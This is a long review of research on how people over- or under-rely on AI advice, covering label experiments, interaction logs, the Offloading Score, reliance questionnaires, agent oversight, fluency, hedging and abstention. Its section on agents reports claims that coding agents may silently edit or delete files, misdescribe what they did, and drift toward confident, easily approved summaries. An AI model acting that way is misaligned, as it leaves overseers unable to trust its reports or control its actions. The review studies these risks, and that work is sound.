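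Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to teachers who saw the algorithm as able and responsible. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people read strictness in an AI as competence. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which were lower on average for the AI than for the human colleague in both the harsh and lenient versions. If teachers leave harsh grades alone because they think highly of the grader, they should have corrected the AI more than the colleague. The teachers also gave these ratings after they had decided whether to accept the suggestion.

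Other experiments with labels have produced different results. In a 2021 study that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In Klingbeil and colleagues' cooperation game, only the AI label had a significant effect. Part of the variation may depend on how the sources are described, since a colleague, an expert and a stranger carry different authority, as do a "new AI product" and ChatGPT. If the experimenter gives both sources the same stated record of accuracy, any remaining difference in their effects is more likely to come from the label itself.

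A researcher needs this control to call the result automation bias, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool can do without it, because the hospital only needs to know how doctors perform with and without the tool.

### Common faults and how they appear in the data

If the AI's errors fall on the hardest cases, people will do worse on those cases even without advice. Suppose unaided readers get 80% right on the cases where the AI is right and 55% on the cases where it is wrong. This 25-point gap exists before anyone sees the AI's advice, so if the gap is larger among readers who use the AI, only the excess over 25 points can be the effect of wrong advice.

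Participants who are confused by the task can also appear to defer to the AI. Those whom the AI has misled should give its particular wrong answer, while those who are merely confused will give various wrong answers. Researchers can check this only if the task has more than two options, because with two there is only one way to be wrong. Low accuracy when the AI is right is another sign that the task was too hard. In the breast-imaging simulation, early-stage residents assigned malignant cases to the correct BI-RADS group only 44% of the time even when the AI was right, so some of their errors with wrong advice must reflect gaps in their knowledge.

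When people see the same cases twice and always use the AI the second time, practice alone may improve their answers. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again with a language model's help on the same day. They could not look anything up in between, but any improvement could still have come partly from thinking about each case a second time. To check for this, researchers can include a few cases that people see twice without AI. If practice helps, people will improve on those cases too. Where the schedule allows, a better remedy is to have half the participants start with the AI.

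Planted errors that are too crude make participants suspicious. The researcher can check for this by plotting how often participants follow the AI on each successive case. A sharp drop after one error suggests that they stopped trusting the tool, but an average over the whole session will hide that drop. If they then reject correct advice too, the experiment is measuring algorithm aversion rather than overreliance.

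Some published rates use the wrong denominator. The 7% in the pathology experiment is 38 harmful changes out of all 560 assisted estimates, but a harmful change was possible only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. If there were 200 such estimates, the experts followed the AI's error in 19% of them. A rate based on all cases falls when the AI makes fewer errors, even if people are just as likely to follow each one. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies, but this tells us little about whether people were equally likely to follow errors unless the AIs in those studies were wrong about as often.

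With few participants, one or two unusual people can produce the whole result. Researchers can detect this by repeating the analysis with each person left out in turn, or by calculating a confidence interval that treats each person, rather than each judgement, as the unit. In that case, the interval will be much wider than one that ignores who made which judgement.

Finally, a study may find no sign of overreliance because it gave people no known errors to follow. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, the researchers checked whether a chatbot's assessments had influenced doctors' notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the doctors had not copied its assessments. But the notes would also look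 alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have to find the cases in which the chatbot was wrong and check whether the doctors repeated its errors.

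## Measuring reliance in conversations and longer tasks

The measures described so far suit a person who receives one piece of advice and either follows it or does not. Work with a chatbot rarely takes that form. Suppose someone planning a trip asks a chatbot for museums, questions one of its suggestions, asks for a cheaper hotel, pastes two of its paragraphs into a document and rewrites one. Researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR because this person never gave a first answer of their own. The conversation also contains no single piece of advice to accept or reject. If the chatbot gave a wrong ticket price early on, the person may have deleted it, copied it, or used it to work out how much was left for the hotel. If they used it for the hotel budget, the error may have affected which hotel they chose even if the wrong price doesn't appear in the finished itinerary.

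Reliance is also hard to measure with agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. The user may see only a plan at the start and a result at the end, with no chance to accept or reject most of the steps in between.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) tested chatbots that ask clarifying questions and recorded whether participants would use each of 540 responses unchanged. Of these responses, 360 broke a requirement of the task. The researchers did not label any choice as overreliance or underreliance, because even someone who clearly asks for a change may have noticed the broken requirement or may simply prefer something else. They also timed how long participants spent on each response, but the button to continue stayed locked for 20 seconds, so the times could not show who would have skipped the reading.

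Some questions have no right answer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask chatbots whether to quit a job or leave a partner. Researchers usually cannot see whether these people followed the advice, and any harm may appear only after many conversations. Yet most experiments measure reliance one interaction at a time, and Raees and Papangelis found little research on how it develops. Some researchers have therefore begun to study how people work instead of what they finally accept.

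### Signs in interaction logs

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. They gave 77 people three tasks to do with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors:

- In a quiz, people ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking.
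- People summarised a 700-word science article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 altered facts.
- People planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers prepared 20 errors, such as false admission prices, for the chatbot to give when someone asked about the relevant topic.

The chatbot defended its errors when challenged. The overreliance score for the summary and the trip was the share of planted errors left in the person's final work. For the quiz, it was how much worse the person ranked the items with the chatbot than without it.

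The researchers then cut the logs into overlapping clips of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar clips. They found 154 groups, of which 54 passed their consistency tests. In 18 of these 54, the people had significantly high or low overreliance scores. The researchers interpreted these groups as five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
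| Copying | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text |
| Reading the task | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page before starting |
| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items independently |
| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small changes at particular places |
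| Hesitating | Quiz | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Pattern absent |

These patterns are only loosely related to overreliance. The other 36 consistent groups had no significant relation to it, and Liu and colleagues write that they have too little data to build a model that predicts it. Four of the five patterns come from a single task. Each clip also gets the person's score for the whole task, so a minute of careful work by someone who did badly overall counts as a sign of overreliance.

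The link between copying and overreliance is partly built into the scoring. Anyone who pastes whole paragraphs into an itinerary also pastes their errors, whatever the person's state of mind. The score is the number of errors left in the itinerary divided by the 20 the researchers prepared, so someone who asked the chatbot about only a few topics could score low without catching any errors.

Nine people showed the hesitation pattern. They suspected a problem and asked the chatbot about it, with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and it gave them a convincing false justification. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources, since little checking combined with heavy reliance may indicate overreliance even when the usual measures look fine. But a follow-up question to the same chatbot is not an independent check, and a researcher who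 counted these questions as checking would have rated some of the most misled participants as careful.

The logs also cannot show why someone worked quickly. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers had told them to use the chatbot. Pasting the chatbot's text may have been a sensible way to finish on time, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Other researchers analyse what people type. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved a puzzle in Connect Four or Othello with an AI assistant and then solved similar puzzles alone. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). The researchers gave the assistant the best move each time to keep its advice accurate, so the experiment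 did not test whether people follow wrong advice. But a person can rely too much even on an assistant that is always right, if overreliance is judged by how well they later perform alone. The correlations do not prove that asking for answers caused the poorer play, because people who understand a game better may also find it easier to talk about their moves.

### The Offloading Score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance as the share of the work that a person hands to AI. Software records the person's screen, clicks and typing, and language models turn the recording into a list of steps and mark the ones done with AI. For each marked step, a language model then estimates the steps that an average person would have taken without AI. If *n* is the number of steps in the observed workflow and *m* the number in the estimated workflow without AI, then

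*Offloading Score* = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*.

Suppose a developer adds a countdown timer to a web page in ten steps. Eight are unassisted, and in the other two the developer asks a chatbot for the timer's code and then for a page layout. The language model estimates that those two steps would have taken seven and five steps by hand, so *m*, the estimated total without AI, is 8 + 7 + 5 = 20. The score is (20 − 10)/20 = 0.5, meaning AI saved half the steps.

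The result depends heavily on the estimate. If the language model had estimated the two steps at four and three, *m* would be 15 and the score would be 0.33. Human raters found more than 85% of a sample of estimated steps plausible, but both estimates for the timer could be plausible. The method also counts every step equally, whether it takes a moment or half an hour of thought.

Checking lowers the score, but so does any other unassisted work. If the developer spends four more steps testing the timer, *n* rises to 14 and *m* to 24, and the score falls to 0.42. Four steps spent choosing colours would lower it by the same amount. Padmakumar and colleagues partly make up for this by also labelling whether people reused each AI output directly, adapted it, questioned it or rejected it.

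The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. That group averaged 0.451, compared with 0.308 for the four-hour group (*p* = 0.018). It also reused AI output directly more often, in 25.6% of labelled interactions compared with 11.9%.

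Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than older measures, which did not differ significantly between the groups, but the evidence for this is thin. The share of the final code that came from AI was 15.2% in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the other (*p* = 0.072). With 20 people per group, the difference between that *p*-value and the 0.018 for their score does not establish that their score is better. The self-report measure in the comparison asked about mental workload, not reliance. A much simpler measure, the share of steps done with AI, also differed significantly between the groups (16.4% against 9.7%, *p* = 0.03) and required no estimate of how people would have worked alone.

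A high Offloading Score does not by itself show overreliance, so Padmakumar and colleagues also used ten questions to test how well the developers understood their own code. Across all 40 developers, the score correlated only weakly with understanding (−0.145). When the researchers left out a cluster of developers who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code well, the correlation strengthened to −0.44. They used the remaining developers to set a threshold for overreliance, above which understanding was usually poor.

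Leaving out the people who contradict a trend will always strengthen it, so the threshold needs testing on new developers. Five of the cluster's 11 members said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build. For them, the estimated workflow without AI describes work they could not have done at the time. They seem to have used AI to learn, and if overreliance is judged by understanding, they did not overrely on it.

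### Self-report scales

Questionnaires are cheap and can cover months of use. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, developed the LLM Reliance Scale and gave it to 382 students at one American university. Students rate 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements describe four kinds of reliance:

- Strategic reliance means using AI deliberately and checking its output, for example by verifying facts against authoritative sources.
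- Instrumental reliance means using AI for limited jobs, such as rephrasing a complex sentence.
- Dialogic reliance means developing a text with AI over several rounds of prompts.
- Dependent reliance means handing over the writing, for example by using AI suggestions with minimal revision.

Hossain assigned each student to the group with that student's highest average rating. The first three groups each had about a third of the students, and the dependent group had only 17 (4.5%).

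The answers do not fully support this division. Students who agreed with the instrumental statements mostly agreed with the dialogic ones too (a correlation of 0.77). A factor analysis, which groups statements that people answer in similar ways, put these two sets together and split the strategic statements into one group about deliberate use and another about checking. In answers to an open question, about 13% of students said they refused to use AI on principle, but the scale gave them the same strategic profiles as careful users.

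Students answered the statements within each group fairly consistently, but Hossain did not compare their answers with drafts or chat logs, so the results don't establish that students do what they report. A student who believes in verifying facts may agree with the statement about doing so but rarely check them. Agreeing with the statements about dependent use doesn't prove overreliance either, since a good suggestion may need little revision. Hossain warns against using the scale to grade students or detect misconduct.

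### What people report and what they do

How much reliance a survey finds can depend heavily on the question. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 software practitioners, most said they would not be comfortable using AI-generated code in a live product without human review. Yet about half said they often or very often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues. A clear majority said they often "ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted LLMs to complete your work tasks", but this item combines two behaviors, so someone who skips meetings but checks the AI's work can't answer it accurately.

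de Souza Santos and colleagues interpret this as caution about AI output combined with a pattern of overreliance in where people look for help. The two answers are compatible, because a developer can ask a chatbot first and still review every line it writes. The question about review also concerns an attitude, how comfortable someone would be, while the others concern behaviour. None of the three overreliance questions asked how often people actually reviewed AI-generated code. All the answers are self-reports, and the researchers do not offer them as estimates of how common these habits are among software engineers.

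Self-reports have differed considerably from behaviour when researchers have compared the two. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said they would use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For easy tasks, the predicted rate was 20% and the actual rate 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort on these tasks, so people may also be wrong about what they gain from it.

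Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people how they used chatbots for personal questions and then analysed their chat histories, about 140,000 messages in all. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Asking the AI to make a decision ranked third in people's reports but first in the histories.

Part of this gap may come from the method, because a language model sorted the messages and may have applied the categories differently from the participants. Afterwards, 51 of the 52 participants accepted the analysis as accurate, but they were judging the output of an automated tool, which people may accept too readily. The histories also record only what people asked, so they don't show whether someone who asked a chatbot about quitting a job followed its answer.

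### Agents and the person who approves their work

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make human oversight worse. Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and file changes faster than anyone can read them, and it may edit or delete files without drawing attention to this. Its account of what it did may also be wrong. Users who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Mitchell et al. also argue that users gradually lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake, as Bainbridge had warned about plant operators.

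The same features also make it harder for a researcher to observe whether users check the work. A click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the user has read the request. Approval rates may also become less informative over time. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may start producing confident summaries that are easy to approve, and approval rates could rise even if the work doesn't improve.

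This position paper draws on earlier research and contains no new measurements, so it does not establish how quickly oversight declines with agents, or in how many users. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only studies that follow users over time can show whether people adapt.

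Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures that such studies could use:

- whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same, or fails to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex
- whether people reject the agent's actions less often as they tire
- whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise
- whether people catch "canaries", known errors planted in the agent's output

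Three of these are ambiguous in the same way as the logs, because people will also approve faster and reject less if the agent has improved or they have learned which of its actions are safe. Canaries help separate these explanations, because a user who still catches the planted errors has not stopped paying attention. But canaries share the problems of other planted errors, since people who often see them will become more watchful than usual. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust to whatever it measures. For example, a developer whose manager tracks review time can leave the window open longer.

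Review time also doesn't measure supervision that happens before an agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set up controls in advance, planned the task with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe their aim as efficient, not perfect, oversight. Someone who has limited which files an agent can change may reasonably spend less time on the final review. But some shortcuts the developers described were riskier, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. A program can pass every test and still fail in a situation that no test covers.

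### Whether skipping a check was reasonable

Suppose two developers each approve an agent's change after five seconds. One change corrects spelling in a help page, and the other alters a payment system. The recorded behaviour is the same, but only the second approval looks reckless. To judge whether either developer relied too much on the agent, a researcher needs the quantities in the cost account, such as how often such changes are wrong and how much harm an error would do. Researchers can't get these from logs, the Offloading Score or questionnaires.

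A researcher could estimate the error rate by having experts audit a random sample of the changes that developers approved without reading. But an audit relies on information that the developer may not have had. A developer who has carefully reviewed the agent's last hundred changes and found one small fault has good reason to skim the next, while one who has approved everything unread since the first day has much less reason, even if the agent is equally reliable. A researcher could tell these two developers apart using logs that go back to the start of use, but not from a single session recorded months later.

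## Testing whether fluent text causes overreliance

Chatbots can write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and many researchers suspect that this makes people accept errors they would otherwise catch. Testing this requires an experiment that varies how fluently an answer is worded without changing whether it is correct. Counting how often people accept a chatbot's errors is not enough, since people who are busy or don't know the subject might accept the same errors in clumsy text.

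### How chatbots differ from alarms and risk scores

| | Alarm or risk score | Chatbot | Could the difference change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One task | Almost any question | Yes, because experience with one topic is a poor guide to another |
| Error rate | Often known for that task | Rarely known for the question at hand | Yes, because people have to guess how much checking is worthwhile |
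| Form of output | A light, a sound or a number | Connected prose, often with reasons | Yes, if people treat good prose as a sign of truth |
| Signs of failure | Other instruments may disagree | The answer may clash with itself or with what the reader knows | Yes, if people notice |
| Sources | Usually none, though the gauges may be close by | None, or links to web pages | Yes, if people open them |
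| Inner workings | A threshold or a formula | Repeated prediction of the next word | Not directly, because users see only the output |

Automated alerts and chatbots differ less in their signs of failure than they seem to. The false fire alert in the Boeing simulation looked just like a true one, and only the other indicators could have shown that it was false. Someone reading a chatbot's answer often has no such indicators in view. Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, argue that people easily spot nonsense on topics they know well but tend to miss it elsewhere, so they must already know the right answer to avoid being misled. This is slightly overstated, because a reader who doesn't know the answer can still look it up.

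Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a search engine returns documents and leaves users to judge them, while a chatbot returns a single finished answer. Links under the answer partly restore users' opportunity to judge the sources for themselves. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which checkable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But citations can also raise trust when the sources only weakly support the answer, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

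Many people never open the source links. In the experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants clicked on a source for about a third of the answers but reported relying on their own reading of the sources for about two thirds. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

The last row of the table, next-word prediction, differs from the others because it affects users only through what appears on the screen, such as a different answer to the same question on another day. Learning how a chatbot works may make someone trust it less, but this changes only the person's belief about the tool.

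### Two cues from psychology

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily people read and process a text. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Although the colour was no evidence of whether a statement was true, people judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance. They did not do so for the hard-to-read ones.

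People may take ease of reading as a sign of truth because it often is one. Familiar statements are easier to read, and a statement people have seen many times is more likely to be true than one somebody has just made up. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, suggest that polished prose was a similar clue. It used to take education and careful editing, so it was a rough sign of a competent author, but people can now produce it with a chatbot with very little effort.

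Confidence is a separate cue. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks had risen. One adviser's estimates were moderate and well matched to the results, while the other's were more extreme than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and think that adviser was more knowledgeable.

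How easy a chatbot's answer is to read can vary separately from how confident it sounds. An experimenter who changes both at once can't tell which one people responded to.

### Chatbots and "bullshit"

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without caring whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. The philosophers object to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the model has misperceived something. The same process produces the chatbot's true and false sentences, and they argue that it is designed to produce plausible text in both cases.

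"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, and the paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least this kind. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, so whether ChatGPT produces it depends on whether a chatbot can have intentions.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied in *Cut the crap* (2025) that "bullshit" is no better a label than "hallucination". A more testable objection is that a model's output may carry information about truth even if the model has no concern for truth. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared the probabilities that three language models assigned to their own answers. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 75%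 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that this doesn't show that the models care about truth, but the information matters more to a user deciding whether to check an answer.

The bullshit account describes how chatbots produce text, so by itself it doesn't predict how readers will respond. People who regarded chatbots as bullshitters might check everything. But the account does imply that a sentence can sound certain when it is probably wrong, which would mislead anyone who takes confidence as a sign of competence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add a claim about readers with the term Epistemia, which means that plausible wording takes the place of evaluating the answer.

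### How to isolate the wording

The experimenter chooses questions with known answers and prepares a right and a wrong reply to each. The experimenter then writes two versions of every reply that make the same claims, one easier to read than the other. Participants see one version of each reply, chosen at random. They rate how likely it is to be right and decide whether to use it, while software records whether they open a source or run a search.

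Suppose people accept the replies at these rates:

| | Harder to read | Easier to read |
|---|---|---|
| Right reply | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong reply | 40% | 50% |

Easier wording raises acceptance of both correct and wrong replies by 10 percentage points. People accept more errors when the text reads well, but they are no worse at telling right from wrong, because they accept correct replies 30 points more often than wrong ones in both columns. If acceptance of wrong replies had risen to 65% instead of 50%, the gap would have shrunk to 15 points, which would mean that the easier wording made errors harder to spot.

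The 10-point rise is overreliance if overreliance is measured by how often people accept wrong advice. But if the chatbot is normally right 95% of the time, the easier wording also increases the share of replies that people handle correctly by 9 points (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10).

Apart from fluency, the two versions must also give participants the same evidence about whether the answer is correct. A longer answer usually contains more reasons, and a phrase such as "I'm not sure" may indicate how likely an error is. The experimenter should also ask participants how easy the text was to read, because the version meant to be harder may not seem harder to them.

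### Ease of reading

Zhang and colleagues describe a "Fluency Trap", in which people trust well-written fabrications. They asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate, while others were written in the same scholarly style but contained inventions, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty". With no label or other aid, people rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the accurate texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43).

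Participants couldn't tell the accurate text from the fabrications, but this result doesn't show that the writing style was the reason. Every summary was well written, and the researchers had excluded self-described experts on the topics. Someone who knows nothing about early silk production might have believed in the Hua Dynasty just as readily if the prose had been clumsy. The topics also differed, since the accurate text in this condition was about quantum computing and the fabrications were about silk and matcha tea. Some participants did say they relied on the writing, and one mentioned how the text "flowed".

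*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) varies fluency directly, though with video instead of text. Reducing a video's visual clarity lowered ratings of how easy it was to process from 86.7 to 57.2, and the credibility of its message from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. But 126 people thought the unclear video was digitally altered, compared with 22 for the clear one. Viewers may have believed the unclear video less because they suspected tampering.

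The evidence for written text is less direct. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited AI-written abstracts were more confident in their edits, and their readability ratings of the abstracts accounted for most of the difference. However, the researchers did not vary readability, and they measured people's confidence in their own work.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes texts that AI systems rewrote about a hundred times in succession. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious or assertive, but what they intended to do did not change accordingly. Repeated rewriting may have changed the content, so the smoother wording may not explain all of the gain in credibility.

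### Longer answers

Steyvers and colleagues varied explanation length and stated confidence separately. In the main part of their research, 179 people judged how likely it was that a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions were right. Each answer included one of three levels of confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The answer itself was the same in all nine versions. For one of the models, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34.

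People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people gave the right one the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

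This is good evidence that length raises belief without improving judgement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. A long explanation is usually slower to read than a short one, and people may have responded to the presence of reasons. Giving weight to reasons is sensible in general, but here the reasons didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

Stated confidence also had a strong effect. People believed answers most when they came with "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal probability by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because they had no better answer to replace one they doubted. When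 people rejected a model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time.

### Answers that begin "I'm not sure"

Kim and colleagues tested hedges on people who could check the AI's answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

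| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, general hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Right answers, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Right answers where the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Right answers where the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse than those who had no AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

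The random hedges could help because participants were able to look up the right answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others, so the phrase seems to have prompted them to check. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, they were also right more often than the group that saw no hedges (43.6% against 33.0%), which suggests that seeing a few hedges made them warier of the AI in general. The same phrase would probably help less where people can't check the answers.

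#### Newer experiments

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used a similar task with 192 people and answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four groups saw the same answers with different displays of uncertainty. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw individual words shaded by the model's uncertainty about them, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. The fourth group saw no scores.

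None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The shaded words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, although a warning should reduce it. With the diagram, people checked less, opening links for 31.8% of answers instead of 55.7% and searching the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. A detailed account of a model's doubts can apparently make people feel that someone has already checked the answer.

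A hedge is more useful if it appears on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI picked one. A comparison group of 43 could see the AI's board, but the others had only its message to judge by. Everyone decided whether to accept the AI's move or step in, for example by asking a question. The researchers changed the message but kept the move the same.

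The table covers the people who could not see the board. The first two columns of figures come from the experiment. The last two give the share of moves that people would handle correctly if the AI were right 36% of the time, as in the experiment, or 80% of the time. Handling a move correctly means accepting it if it is right and stepping in if it is wrong.

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Handled correctly, AI 36% right | Handled correctly, AI 80% right |
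|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 43% | 68% |
| With a description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| With description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% | 72% |
| With description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% | 58% |

The description alone prevented many errors with no downside, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges placed by someone who knew the right answers prevented more. But hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did more harm than good. On these moves, that uncertainty predicted errors no better than chance, so people stepped in on many right moves. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people reacted to each kind of move in the same way, those hedges would leave them worse off than the original message. The harm would be smaller if stepping in only meant asking a question.

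Poelitz and colleagues say that hedging did not improve accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but accuracy rose by about nine points. The two experiments are compatible, because a poorly aimed hedge can help people who can look up the answer and hurt those who have only the message.

Participants judged exchanges with GPT-4.1, so neither of these 2026 experiments tests how people respond to the wording of the newest models. It is also uncertain whether those models express uncertainty better. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5 16.7% and the later GPT-5.5 6.2%.

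### When the AI gives no answer

A chatbot can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 20, including 12 it would have got wrong. It is then right on 72 of the remaining 80, or 90%, so people have good reason to accept more of its answers.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people accept more of an AI's advice when it sometimes withholds advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, choosing first and then seeing the AI's advice. For one group, the AI advised every time. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched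 to the recommended option.

The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. The 115 who rated it highest accepted 38.2% of the advice when the AI always advised and 53.3% when it had sometimes declined. The rest accepted 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Self-rated experts who always got advice seem to have tired of it. When their first choice was poor, they accepted the advice 56.7% of the time early on but 41.4% later, while acceptance in the other group did not fall.

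Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another. The self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes declined (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6). But in the researchers' analysis, reduced burden accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The instructions may have contributed, because they told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. However, acceptance was similar in the two groups before the AI first declined, which suggests that the instructions alone did not cause the difference.

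All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results are about underuse, not overreliance. An AI that sometimes declines might also make confident users more willing to accept its errors. Giving users wrong advice in the last two decisions would test that.

### The size of the effects

People's agreement with an AI usually depends less on its wording than on whether its answer is right. Without uncertainty scores, participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment agreed with 82.7% of right answers and 51.7% of wrong ones, a difference of 31 percentage points. No score display changed agreement by more than about 6 points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no hedges agreed with right answers 21.5 points more often than with wrong ones. First-person hedges reduced agreement by 6 points overall, and by about 15 points when the AI was wrong.

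In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, wording mattered more than correctness. With the original message, people who could not see the board accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often, while adding well-aimed hedges to the description cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points. Correctness affects behaviour only through other evidence, such as a web page or the reader's own knowledge. People answering medical questions could search for that evidence, but these puzzle groups had only the message, so they relied more on its wording.

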